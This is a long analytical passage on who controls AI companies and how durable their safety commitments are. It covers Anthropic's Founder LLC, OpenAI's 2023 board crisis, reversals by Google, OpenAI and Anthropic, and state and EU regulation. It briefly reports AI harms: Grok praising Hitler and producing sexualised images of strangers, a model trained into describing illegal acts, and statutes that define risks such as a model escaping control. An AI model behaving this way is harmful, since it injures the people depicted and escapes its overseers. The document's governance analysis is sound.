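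When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it added a second layer. Seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly own a company called Founder LLC, whose single share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Each has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). Each also has 1.6% of all votes through their own shares (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Together they control 50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3% of the votes, almost exactly Zuckerberg's percentage at Meta, although they own only about 10% of the company (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

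Outside shareholders are thus as powerless at Anthropic as at Meta. But Amodei is not a controlling leader, because he needs three of his co-founders to agree with him. All seven together also cannot elect or remove the Trust's four directors. How much the other six restrain him is debatable. One of them is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a close-knit group that has stayed united since leaving OpenAI in 2020. As the worked example on veto holders showed, colleagues who nearly always agree add little protection to a promise. The Trust is in principle the better check, because its members do not work for Amodei.

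Anthropic has also planned for the co-founders' departure. Once most of them have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of seats up for election each year (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Staggered terms are one of the takeover defences that Johnson and his co-authors studied. For now, Anthropic is a controlled company under the stock exchange's rules, and it uses the exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

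Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business and can remove them. Investors cannot vote them out. However, largely the same people sit on both boards, including Altman, so the foundation is unlikely to disagree with the board it oversees.

### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had even more freedom in November 2023, when a nonprofit board of six controlled the company outright. Investors had no votes, Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, and the directors chose their own successors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

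By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the episode and concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a disagreement about product safety. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

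Altman had none of Zuckerberg's protection and still kept his job. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive depends on whether staff are willing to work for someone else. Many of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back because they admired him, and his absence also put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. An ordinary board can order a chief executive to back down only if the staff would not leave with him.

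The directors also handled the dismissal badly, giving no detailed reasons and failing to prepare their most important partner. A better-organised board might have won. Although the attempt failed, Altman had to accept an outside investigation and stayed off the board for almost four months. No director could impose that on Musk at SpaceX. But anyone at OpenAI who considers resisting Altman today knows how the last attempt ended, so OpenAI may be closer to founder control than its legal structure suggests.

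### Three safety commitments

In June 2018, after thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Pichai published principles listing four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. That October Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It kept the commitment for six more years.

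On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google gave the public no notice, and the post did not mention that the weapons pledge was gone. Human rights organisations objected, as did some employees on an internal message board.

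Google meets one of the four tests because it reversed a specific public commitment, but it is unclear who decided, how long the discussion took or whether the company skipped any review. Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, and it had never promised to consult anyone. Nothing public suggests that Page or Brin ordered the change.

In April 2025, OpenAI weakened the commitments in its December 2023 safety framework without withdrawing them. The new version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

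Critics feared a race in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a safeguard does little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The idea was not new. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar footnote since October 2024, and the word "uniquely" in Meta's first framework had much the same effect. OpenAI published the clause but gave no advance notice, and it is unknown who proposed it. As far as outsiders can tell, the company has not yet used it.

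Anthropic's reversal was the most serious of the three. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. It mainly argued that the world would not be safer if one careful company stopped while others carried on.

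This is close to the problem Kydland and Prescott described, since by 2026 the pledge had earned Anthropic people's trust and a pause had become far more expensive. Anthropic could reply that the facts had also changed, because it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules and most had not. Both explanations can be true. Many people who had praised the policy were still disappointed, because the pledge to stop had set it apart.

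However, there is no sign that Anthropic skipped the steps its policy required for changes, which were consulting the Trust and then getting the board's approval. The Trust did not object publicly. Its appointees were not yet a majority of the directors, but nothing suggests that they would have voted differently from the rest. The reversal was therefore a collective decision and, as far as is known, one made after deliberation. The review process Anthropic had built around its most important promise did not prevent the company from dropping it.

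In the same week, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost government business as a result. The two events concerned different promises, and Anthropic kept the one the government opposed, though some critics treated both events as a single retreat.

Of these commitments, Google's lasted 80 months, Anthropic's 29, and OpenAI's original wording 16. At controlled companies, the promises Musk broke at Twitter lasted between 22 days and about four months, but Meta kept its American fact-checking programme for eight years under Zuckerberg. That is longer than any of the others, though the programme was a policy and not a promise. The difference between Musk and everyone else is clearer than the difference between controlled companies and the rest.

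These durations are also a crude measure of durability, which here means how long a commitment survives once keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic never had to pause under its pledge, so the 29 months may be weak evidence of how durable the pledge was. Google has the best record of the three by this definition of durability.

A developer without a controlling leader can also put safety ahead of a product release. OpenAI cancelled a model release planned for October 2026 over safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The cancellation came two weeks after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for similar reasons.

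### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica is the closest parallel to the loosening of Grok's limits on sexual images. The idea was public well before Altman announced it. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and The Decoder reported that the company was considering a "grown-up mode". According to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025), the revised rules already permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts.

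Altman nevertheless surprised his own employees in mid-October when he promised on X that verified adults would get erotica that December. He had not warned them, and OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The investor Mark Cuban predicted the plan would "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the age checks. Altman answered that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and that teenagers would still get stricter treatment.

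Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Futurism reports that she called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees may have concluded that objecting was risky.

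The same month, OpenAI briefed the wellbeing council, a group of eight researchers and experts. All of them opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get access. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

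Data supported their worry about minors. OpenAI estimates a user's age from behaviour, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let in as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI said its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

OpenAI also found it harder than expected to train a model to write explicit material after years of training it not to, and some of the new training data led the model to describe illegal acts, including incest (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)).

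The launch slipped from December to early 2026 (Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*). In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). On 26 March it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual conversations first. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that some staff had asked how erotica served OpenAI's mission and that investors saw a risk to its reputation. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's scandal that winter had alarmed the investors.

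The plan still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI next moved to tighten controls on sexual material, announcing in November a tool for detecting images of child abuse and new warnings for users who ask for such material (The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026)).

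Both companies wanted more adult content and pressed on after people responsible for safety had objected. xAI released its product and restricted it only under pressure from governments, whereas OpenAI stopped before release. OpenAI's advisory council had no more formal power than the safety staff at X. Investors seem to have made the difference, because Altman could not ignore their complaints as easily as Musk could. This supports the claim that dispersed control gives more people a way to stop a change.

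But the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison. OpenAI planned erotic text for adults, while Grok altered photographs of strangers, so less was at stake in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had also seen the Grok scandal before it decided, a warning xAI did not have. By then it was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. It was also cutting other side projects, and closed its video app Sora in the same week, so it might have shelved erotica even if nobody had objected. OpenAI gave the same reason for both decisions, a shift of focus to other products (Thubron, 2026, *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*).

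### Do the controlled companies stand out?

The main cases from all seven companies look like this side by side:

| Case | Did the company drop a commitment? | How abruptly? |
|---|---|---|
| X: Trump's return, November 2022 | Yes | After a one-day poll, without the promised council |
| X: ban on the jet account, December 2022 | Yes | Within about a day of the incident Musk cited |
| xAI: Grok's political prompts, July 2025 | No specific one | Several changes in ten days |
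| xAI: image editing for all, December 2025 | In effect, since X's written rules forbade the results | Slowly, after months of warnings |
| Meta: hate speech and fact-checking, January 2025 | A long-standing policy, and arguably a pledge to consult | About 40 days, without the usual review |
| Meta: closed Muse Spark, April 2026 | Partly | Nine months after Zuckerberg's first public reservation |
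| Google: weapons pledge, February 2025 | Yes | No public notice, internal process unknown |
| OpenAI: clause on rivals, April 2025 | Weakened | No public notice, internal process unknown |
| OpenAI: adult mode, October 2025 | No, a change of policy that it announced and then shelved | Announced without warning to staff, never launched |
| Anthropic: pledge to pause, February 2026 | Yes | Through its normal procedure |
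| Microsoft | None known | Not applicable |

Companies with a controlling leader dropped commitments, and so did companies without one. The clearest cases of a leader skipping his own company's review are at X and Meta, as critics of founder control would expect. But a simple calculation shows that this pattern is weak evidence.

Suppose that X, xAI and Meta have each made at least one abrupt reversal and that the other four companies have made none. If abruptness had nothing to do with control, any three of the seven companies would be equally likely to be the abrupt ones. There are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven, and only one consists of the three controlled companies. The one-sided p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this favourable to the theory, is therefore 1/35, or about 0.03. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as worth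 taking seriously.

Now suppose that one of the other four has made an abrupt reversal too. There are 35 ways to choose the four abrupt companies, and four of these include all three controlled ones, so p rises to 4/35, or about 0.11. It rises further with each additional case. It is also higher throughout if X and xAI count as one company, which is reasonable because they had the same owner and merged in 2025:

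| Abrupt companies among the four without a controlling leader | p, with X and xAI separate | p, with X and xAI as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/35 = 0.03 | 1/15 = 0.07 |
| 1 | 4/35 = 0.11 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 10/35 = 0.29 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

Which row applies is a matter of judgement. Altman's post about erotica was abrupt by most people's standards, but the policy never took effect. Google's deletion may have followed months of discussion or a single meeting. xAI, conversely, may not count as abrupt, because its fastest changes broke no specific promise and its most harmful one was slow. If neither xAI nor any of the four companies without a controlling leader counts as abrupt, two of the seven companies do, and both have controlling leaders. Three of the 21 possible pairs consist of two such companies, so p is 0.14, and a single debatable classification is enough to make the result statistically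 insignificant.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the companies acted independently. Meta followed X in replacing fact-checkers with notes from users, and problems with Grok helped lead OpenAI to drop its adult mode. Whoever classifies the cases as abrupt or orderly also knows who controls each company, so their expectations could easily bias the classification.

The most basic problem is that Musk and Zuckerberg account for every controlled case here. A larger sample of their decisions would not show how other controlling leaders behave. It would help more to add developers with different controlling leaders, such as DeepSeek in China, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly owns most of the company.

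The cases also come mostly from press reports, and journalists notice a sudden change more readily than a promise that quietly lapses. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team leading that research the following May, and Fortune later reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI never announced that it was dropping the promise, so the reversal has no clear date. Musk tends to announce his reversals to his followers within minutes, which makes them much easier to count.

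## What can bind a leader who controls the votes?

Zuckerberg and Musk can each replace a director who objects to them, so a rule inside Meta or SpaceX normally lasts only as long as they want it to. A constraint can bind such a leader only if he cannot remove it, or if removing it would be slow or expensive.

### Devices inside the company

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | What undoing or ignoring it costs the leader |
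|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee on safety | The directors, whom he elects | One board meeting | Criticism, perhaps a director's resignation |
| Benefit-corporation status | The shareholders, so in practice the leader | One vote | Very little |
| Trust that elects some of the directors | Depends on the charter, often a large supermajority of votes | Months | A public dispute with the trustees |
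| Time limit on ten-vote shares | The leader, unless other shareholders must agree separately | One charter amendment | Angry investors, perhaps a lower share price |
| Outside review body | The company, by ending its funding | Years, if it has paid in advance | A public rebuke |

Most of these constraints need the leader's consent because they depend on the company's charter, the document that sets out voting rights. Normally the board proposes a change to the charter and the shareholders approve it. In Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, a class of shares also votes separately on any amendment that would take away its special rights. Zuckerberg could therefore block an amendment that took away his ten-vote shares either with his 61% of all votes or in the separate Class B vote, because he holds nearly all the Class B shares.

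The proposal for one vote per share at Meta's 2026 meeting asked the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or over another period that the board could justify, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a page from the investor network PRI. The Council of Institutional Investors also recommends seven years. If Facebook had accepted that limit when it listed in May 2012, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have expired in May 2019. He would then have made the January 2025 changes with votes roughly in line with his equity of about 13%, and the directors could have dismissed him.

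A founder is most likely to accept a time limit on his extra votes before the company goes public, while he still needs investors' money. SpaceX's investors did not get one, since Class B holders keep their separate vote for as long as any Class B share exists. An agreed limit is secure only if ordinary shareholders have a separate vote on removing it, because otherwise the founder can use his extra votes to remove it himself.

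xAI shows how little benefit-corporation status can matter. The directors of a benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Musk set xAI up as one in Nevada in 2023, and xAI gave up the status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025. Keeping the status might not have restrained him much, because usually only shareholders can sue over the public purpose. In Delaware, even they must hold 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less.

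A trust like Anthropic's is harder to undo, so a controlling leader would give up more by creating one. But under Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. A man with 82% of a company's votes might meet that threshold alone.

Meta's Oversight Board is unusually well protected for a body that a company created. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so Zuckerberg cannot take the money back. Meta also cannot change the board's charter unless the board's trustees and members agree. Zuckerberg can still decline to pay more when the money runs out. And in January 2025 Meta did not need to abolish the board to change its content rules, because it could change them without asking the board.

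Zuckerberg accepted a much firmer committee because a government required it. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a claim by the US Federal Trade Commission that the company had violated an earlier privacy order. The settlement also created an independent privacy committee of the board. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority can remove them. Zuckerberg must personally certify the company's compliance, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. The order lasts 20 years, and he cannot change it alone.

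A similar committee could oversee AI safety, but the size of the supermajority needed to remove a member would matter. If removal took two thirds of all votes, Musk could remove a member by himself, but Zuckerberg could not.

### Can shareholders sue?

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controlling leader can sometimes take him to court. In Delaware he owes the company and its other shareholders a duty of loyalty when he uses his control. If he stands on both sides of a deal, as Musk did when xAI bought X, Delaware judges have traditionally made the controlling shareholder prove that the price and the process were fair.

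When a company changes its content policy, judges presume that its directors acted honestly and with adequate information, and they do not ask whether the decision was wise. An investor who sued over Meta's decision to drop its fact-checkers would have almost no chance of winning. She would have a better case if the directors had knowingly let the company break the law or had ignored clear warnings that it was doing so. A lawsuit can therefore reinforce a promise that another law already enforces, but it adds little to a voluntary one.

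Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC led to a lawsuit of this kind. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of failing to prevent the privacy violations, and the case settled for $190 million, more than seven years after the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The sponsor of the Meta proposal on PRI's page calls this the second-largest settlement on record in a suit over directors' oversight, but it was less than 4% of what the company had paid the FTC. In such suits the money goes to the company, not to the users whose data it misused.

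Delaware made these suits harder in March 2025. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders now protects most deals with a controlling shareholder, although a deal that takes the company private still needs both to be protected. The new law strengthens the presumption that a director is independent if the board has found that he meets the stock exchange's test. It also frees controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

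The law also narrows the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. This less noticed change may matter more for policy reversals, because shareholders will now find it harder to get messages between executives, which are often the best evidence of who made a decision.

A controlling leader can also choose which state's law applies to him. Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package at Tesla (a higher court later restored it). *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) describes two further barriers.

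First, only a shareholder with at least 3% of SpaceX's shares may sue the directors on the company's behalf. Tully expected the listing to value SpaceX at about $1.5 trillion, which would make 3% worth about $45 billion. He concludes that probably only Musk could sue, and Musk would normally be the defendant. Google, which bought a large stake in 2015, may also qualify, but a pension fund certainly would not.

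Second, shareholders must take their claims to binding arbitration, which rules out class actions and, in practice, most appeals. SpaceX told investors that this could limit their ability to pursue some claims and make those claims more expensive to pursue. Adam Moskowitz, a class-action lawyer, told Tully that companies overwhelmingly do better in arbitration. Moskowitz has a financial interest in class actions, but pension funds without that interest also objected. Arbitration is also usually private, so internal messages that would come out at a trial may never become public.

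Texas has also made it harder for shareholders to put proposals on the ballot. Those rules concern investors, and state attorneys general can still sue SpaceX, as three did over Grok's images.

### California, New York and Illinois

A leader who can rewrite his charter or move his company to Texas cannot repeal a California statute. Three states have passed similar laws on the safety frameworks of AI developers:

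| Law | Duties on frameworks begin | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish a report with each new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and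 made in good faith.

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. California can now also fine it. But the developer still writes the framework, and the law sets almost no minimum standard for its contents, so a leader who finds a commitment inconvenient can change it instead of violating it.

When a leader makes a "material modification" to the policy, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires only an explanation, which may come four weeks after the change. It does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company makes the first judgement on whether it must justify a change.

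Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and published its reasons. Meta replaced its framework that April. The state could not veto either decision.

The laws also cover only a narrow set of dangers. Under their definition, a catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with certain weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes control. Grok's political prompts, its pictures of undressed strangers and Meta's rules on insults all fall outside this definition. If the three laws had been in force since 2022, they would not have required a published justification for any of those changes.

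California's protection for employees could matter more at a controlled company. A developer must not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general. Large developers must also let safety staff report anonymously inside the company, and share these reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. If an engineer at SpaceX accused Musk of overriding the framework, the other directors would hear about it. The directors could not dismiss Musk, but the engineer could also report to the attorney general.

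After an amendment, New York's law closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Unlike California's law, the New York law gives a state office power to write detailed rules, but it omits California's protection for employees, according to Davis Polk (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to disclose their owners, but a listed company has to name only those with an interest of at least 50%. If "interest" means equity, the list would leave out both Zuckerberg, with 13%, and Musk, with 46%.

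Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days.

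The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. This is close to a test of whether anyone in the company can refuse the chief executive. An honest auditor at a controlled company would have to report that the head of safety keeps her authority only while the leader allows it. But the company chooses its auditor, and the audit provisions do not stop it from choosing a more agreeable one the next year. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified to do these audits at first, because financial auditors rarely know AI safety and safety researchers rarely have audit experience.

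The penalties are small for companies of this size. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so $1 million is less than three minutes of its revenue. A company might commit several violations at once, and executives dislike being sued by a state whatever the amount. But the fine would not deter a leader who thought breaking his framework would win a race with a rival. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so enforcement also depends on one elected official's priorities.

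Congress could override all three laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard with mandatory frameworks and audits, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). A White House proposal summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) would also displace state AI laws, without creating a new regulator. Musk and Zuckerberg, like anyone else, can lobby for a weaker federal law, but neither controls the vote in Congress.

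### The European Union

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be about $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

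The Commission also offers a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, the executive who helped carry out the January 2025 changes, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

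xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the European Commission lists it separately from the full signatories. Outlook Business (2025) reports that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. It is unusual for xAI to have accepted a safety commitment that Meta declined, and it counts somewhat in Musk's favour. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office each update to its safety framework within five business days, which is a much shorter delay than California's.

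A company that declines the code must still comply with the law, so Zuckerberg could choose only how Meta complies. TechInformed reported that companies that stayed out would have to show in other ways that they met their obligations. They also lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

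A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, covers social networks such as X and Facebook, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. It requires the largest platforms to assess a feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on, for example, illegal content or children's safety. The American laws described above have no such rule for content. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its platform. If X did not, that failure was itself an offence in Europe. The law did not prevent the release, though, and investigations under it have typically taken years.

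### When does a promise become enforceable?

Consumer-protection law covers promises that no AI law mentions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company can be liable even if it signed nothing and did not intend to deceive. If a developer advertises that experts test every model before release and then releases one untested, the advertisement may be used as evidence against it.

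A company's first case for deceiving users often ends in an order not to do it again rather than a large fine, but breaking the order is expensive. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking the order.

The law mostly punishes a company for keeping up a statement that is no longer true, and generally doesn't force it to keep a policy forever. The chief executive of Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot developer, could lawfully have announced that the rule against parodies of politicians was ending. Her legal risk comes mainly from the nine days that the old rule stayed on the website. X had the same problem on a much larger scale with its "zero tolerance" policy on non-consensual nudity. Musk broke his word more plainly when he announced that Trump could return to Twitter, but he didn't conceal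 the change.

The legally safest course for a company is therefore to promise little, in vague language, and to withdraw a promise openly before breaking it. The public benefits from the open withdrawal but not from the vagueness.

An existing regulatory order can also stop a controlling leader before he acts. In December 2022, Musk told Twitter's staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems. Security employees feared that this would expose users' private data and violate an FTC order, so they arranged for staff to retrieve the material instead. Nobody inside the company could outvote Musk, but the order gave employees a reason to refuse and a penalty they could cite. The FTC's chair described the episode in a 2024 letter to Congress.

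Without such an order, a regulator can usually act only after the change has happened. The state laws on frameworks make a reversal visible, and consumer law penalises hiding it. Only a court injunction or the Commission's power to restrict a product can stop a reversal from continuing. The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 came within days of government action, but by then Grok had made millions of sexualised images.

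### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of other AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord imposes no new legal requirements. Its four layers are controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

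At Microsoft, such a committee could ask the rest of the board to overrule the chief executive. At Meta, its members would owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. SpaceX's committee would be weaker still, because even the full board cannot dismiss Musk. The committee might find a serious fault and order a repair but have no way to enforce it. It could still make the fault uncomfortable to ignore, because a director who resigns over safety attracts attention and leaves the auditor's report as evidence.

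The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what they are audited against. A leader can also leave the accord at any time, though doing so would annoy Trump. For companies that depend on federal contracts and friendly regulators, that may be a stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty, but it protects only the promises that the president cares about.

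Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. If it does, Facebook's privacy committee would be a useful model. The rules would need to specify who chooses the committee's members and prevent the leader from removing them unilaterally. An "independent" committee without that protection would meet the accord's wording but change little at Meta or SpaceX.

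### Advertisers, app stores, customers and staff

Private companies and individuals can react faster than regulators. Many advertisers left after Musk bought Twitter, but he did not restore the old rules. When advertisers left over an antisemitic post he had endorsed, he told them in November 2023, using an obscenity, that he did not want them back. In August 2024, X sued several advertisers that had left and an industry group that set standards for where advertisements appear. The group shut down within days. At an ordinary company, shareholders might have dismissed a chief executive who treated his largest customers this way, but nobody could make Musk stop, and he could afford to lose the money.

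App stores have more power over a single product. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, within days of the attack on the Capitol. Apple readmitted it that spring after Parler tightened its moderation. Controlling Parler's votes gave no one a say in what Apple allowed in its store. Apple and Google use this power selectively. In January 2026 three American senators asked them to remove X and Grok over the sexual images, but both apps stayed in the stores.

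Large customers can make a promise enforceable by writing it into a contract, and they have a reason to enforce it. But they may not care about the same promises as the public does. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler.

Staff can refuse to work, leak documents or leave. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so losing many of them slows a leader's progress. OpenAI's employees forced out most of the directors who had dismissed Altman, which shows that staff can be powerful when nearly all of them agree, but also that they may use that power to protect a leader. At Twitter, Musk lost most of the workforce within a few months but kept the service running with those who stayed.

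### Do firm commitments prevent good corrections?

The people who run these companies have a serious objection to stronger constraints, because anything that delays a bad reversal will also delay a good one. On 8 July 2025, the day Grok praised Hitler, xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok's prompt. A rule requiring two weeks' notice would have kept that permission in place until 22 July. Meta could likewise withdraw its rules on romantic chats with children immediately because nobody else had to approve.

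Exceptions can deal with part of this problem. A company could tighten a safeguard at once and explain afterwards, but give notice before loosening one. Kydland and Prescott allowed a similar exception for emergencies. It is not always obvious, though, whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. Dropping a test that has proved worthless looks like loosening even if it frees researchers for a better one, and Meta argued that its looser speech rules protected users from wrongful removals. In doubtful cases the company could treat the change as a loosening, which would delay it by a couple of weeks and require a page of reasons.

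A duty to give notice and reasons is also much less rigid than a veto. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second reviewer blocks some justified withdrawals along with the unjustified ones. The duty blocks neither, so a leader who has already made up his mind can publish boilerplate reasons, wait two weeks and go ahead.

Leaders who control the votes do sometimes respond to criticism. Musk withdrew Twitter's ban on links to rival networks after users complained. If he had published the rule two days before it took effect, he would have heard the same complaints while it was still a draft.
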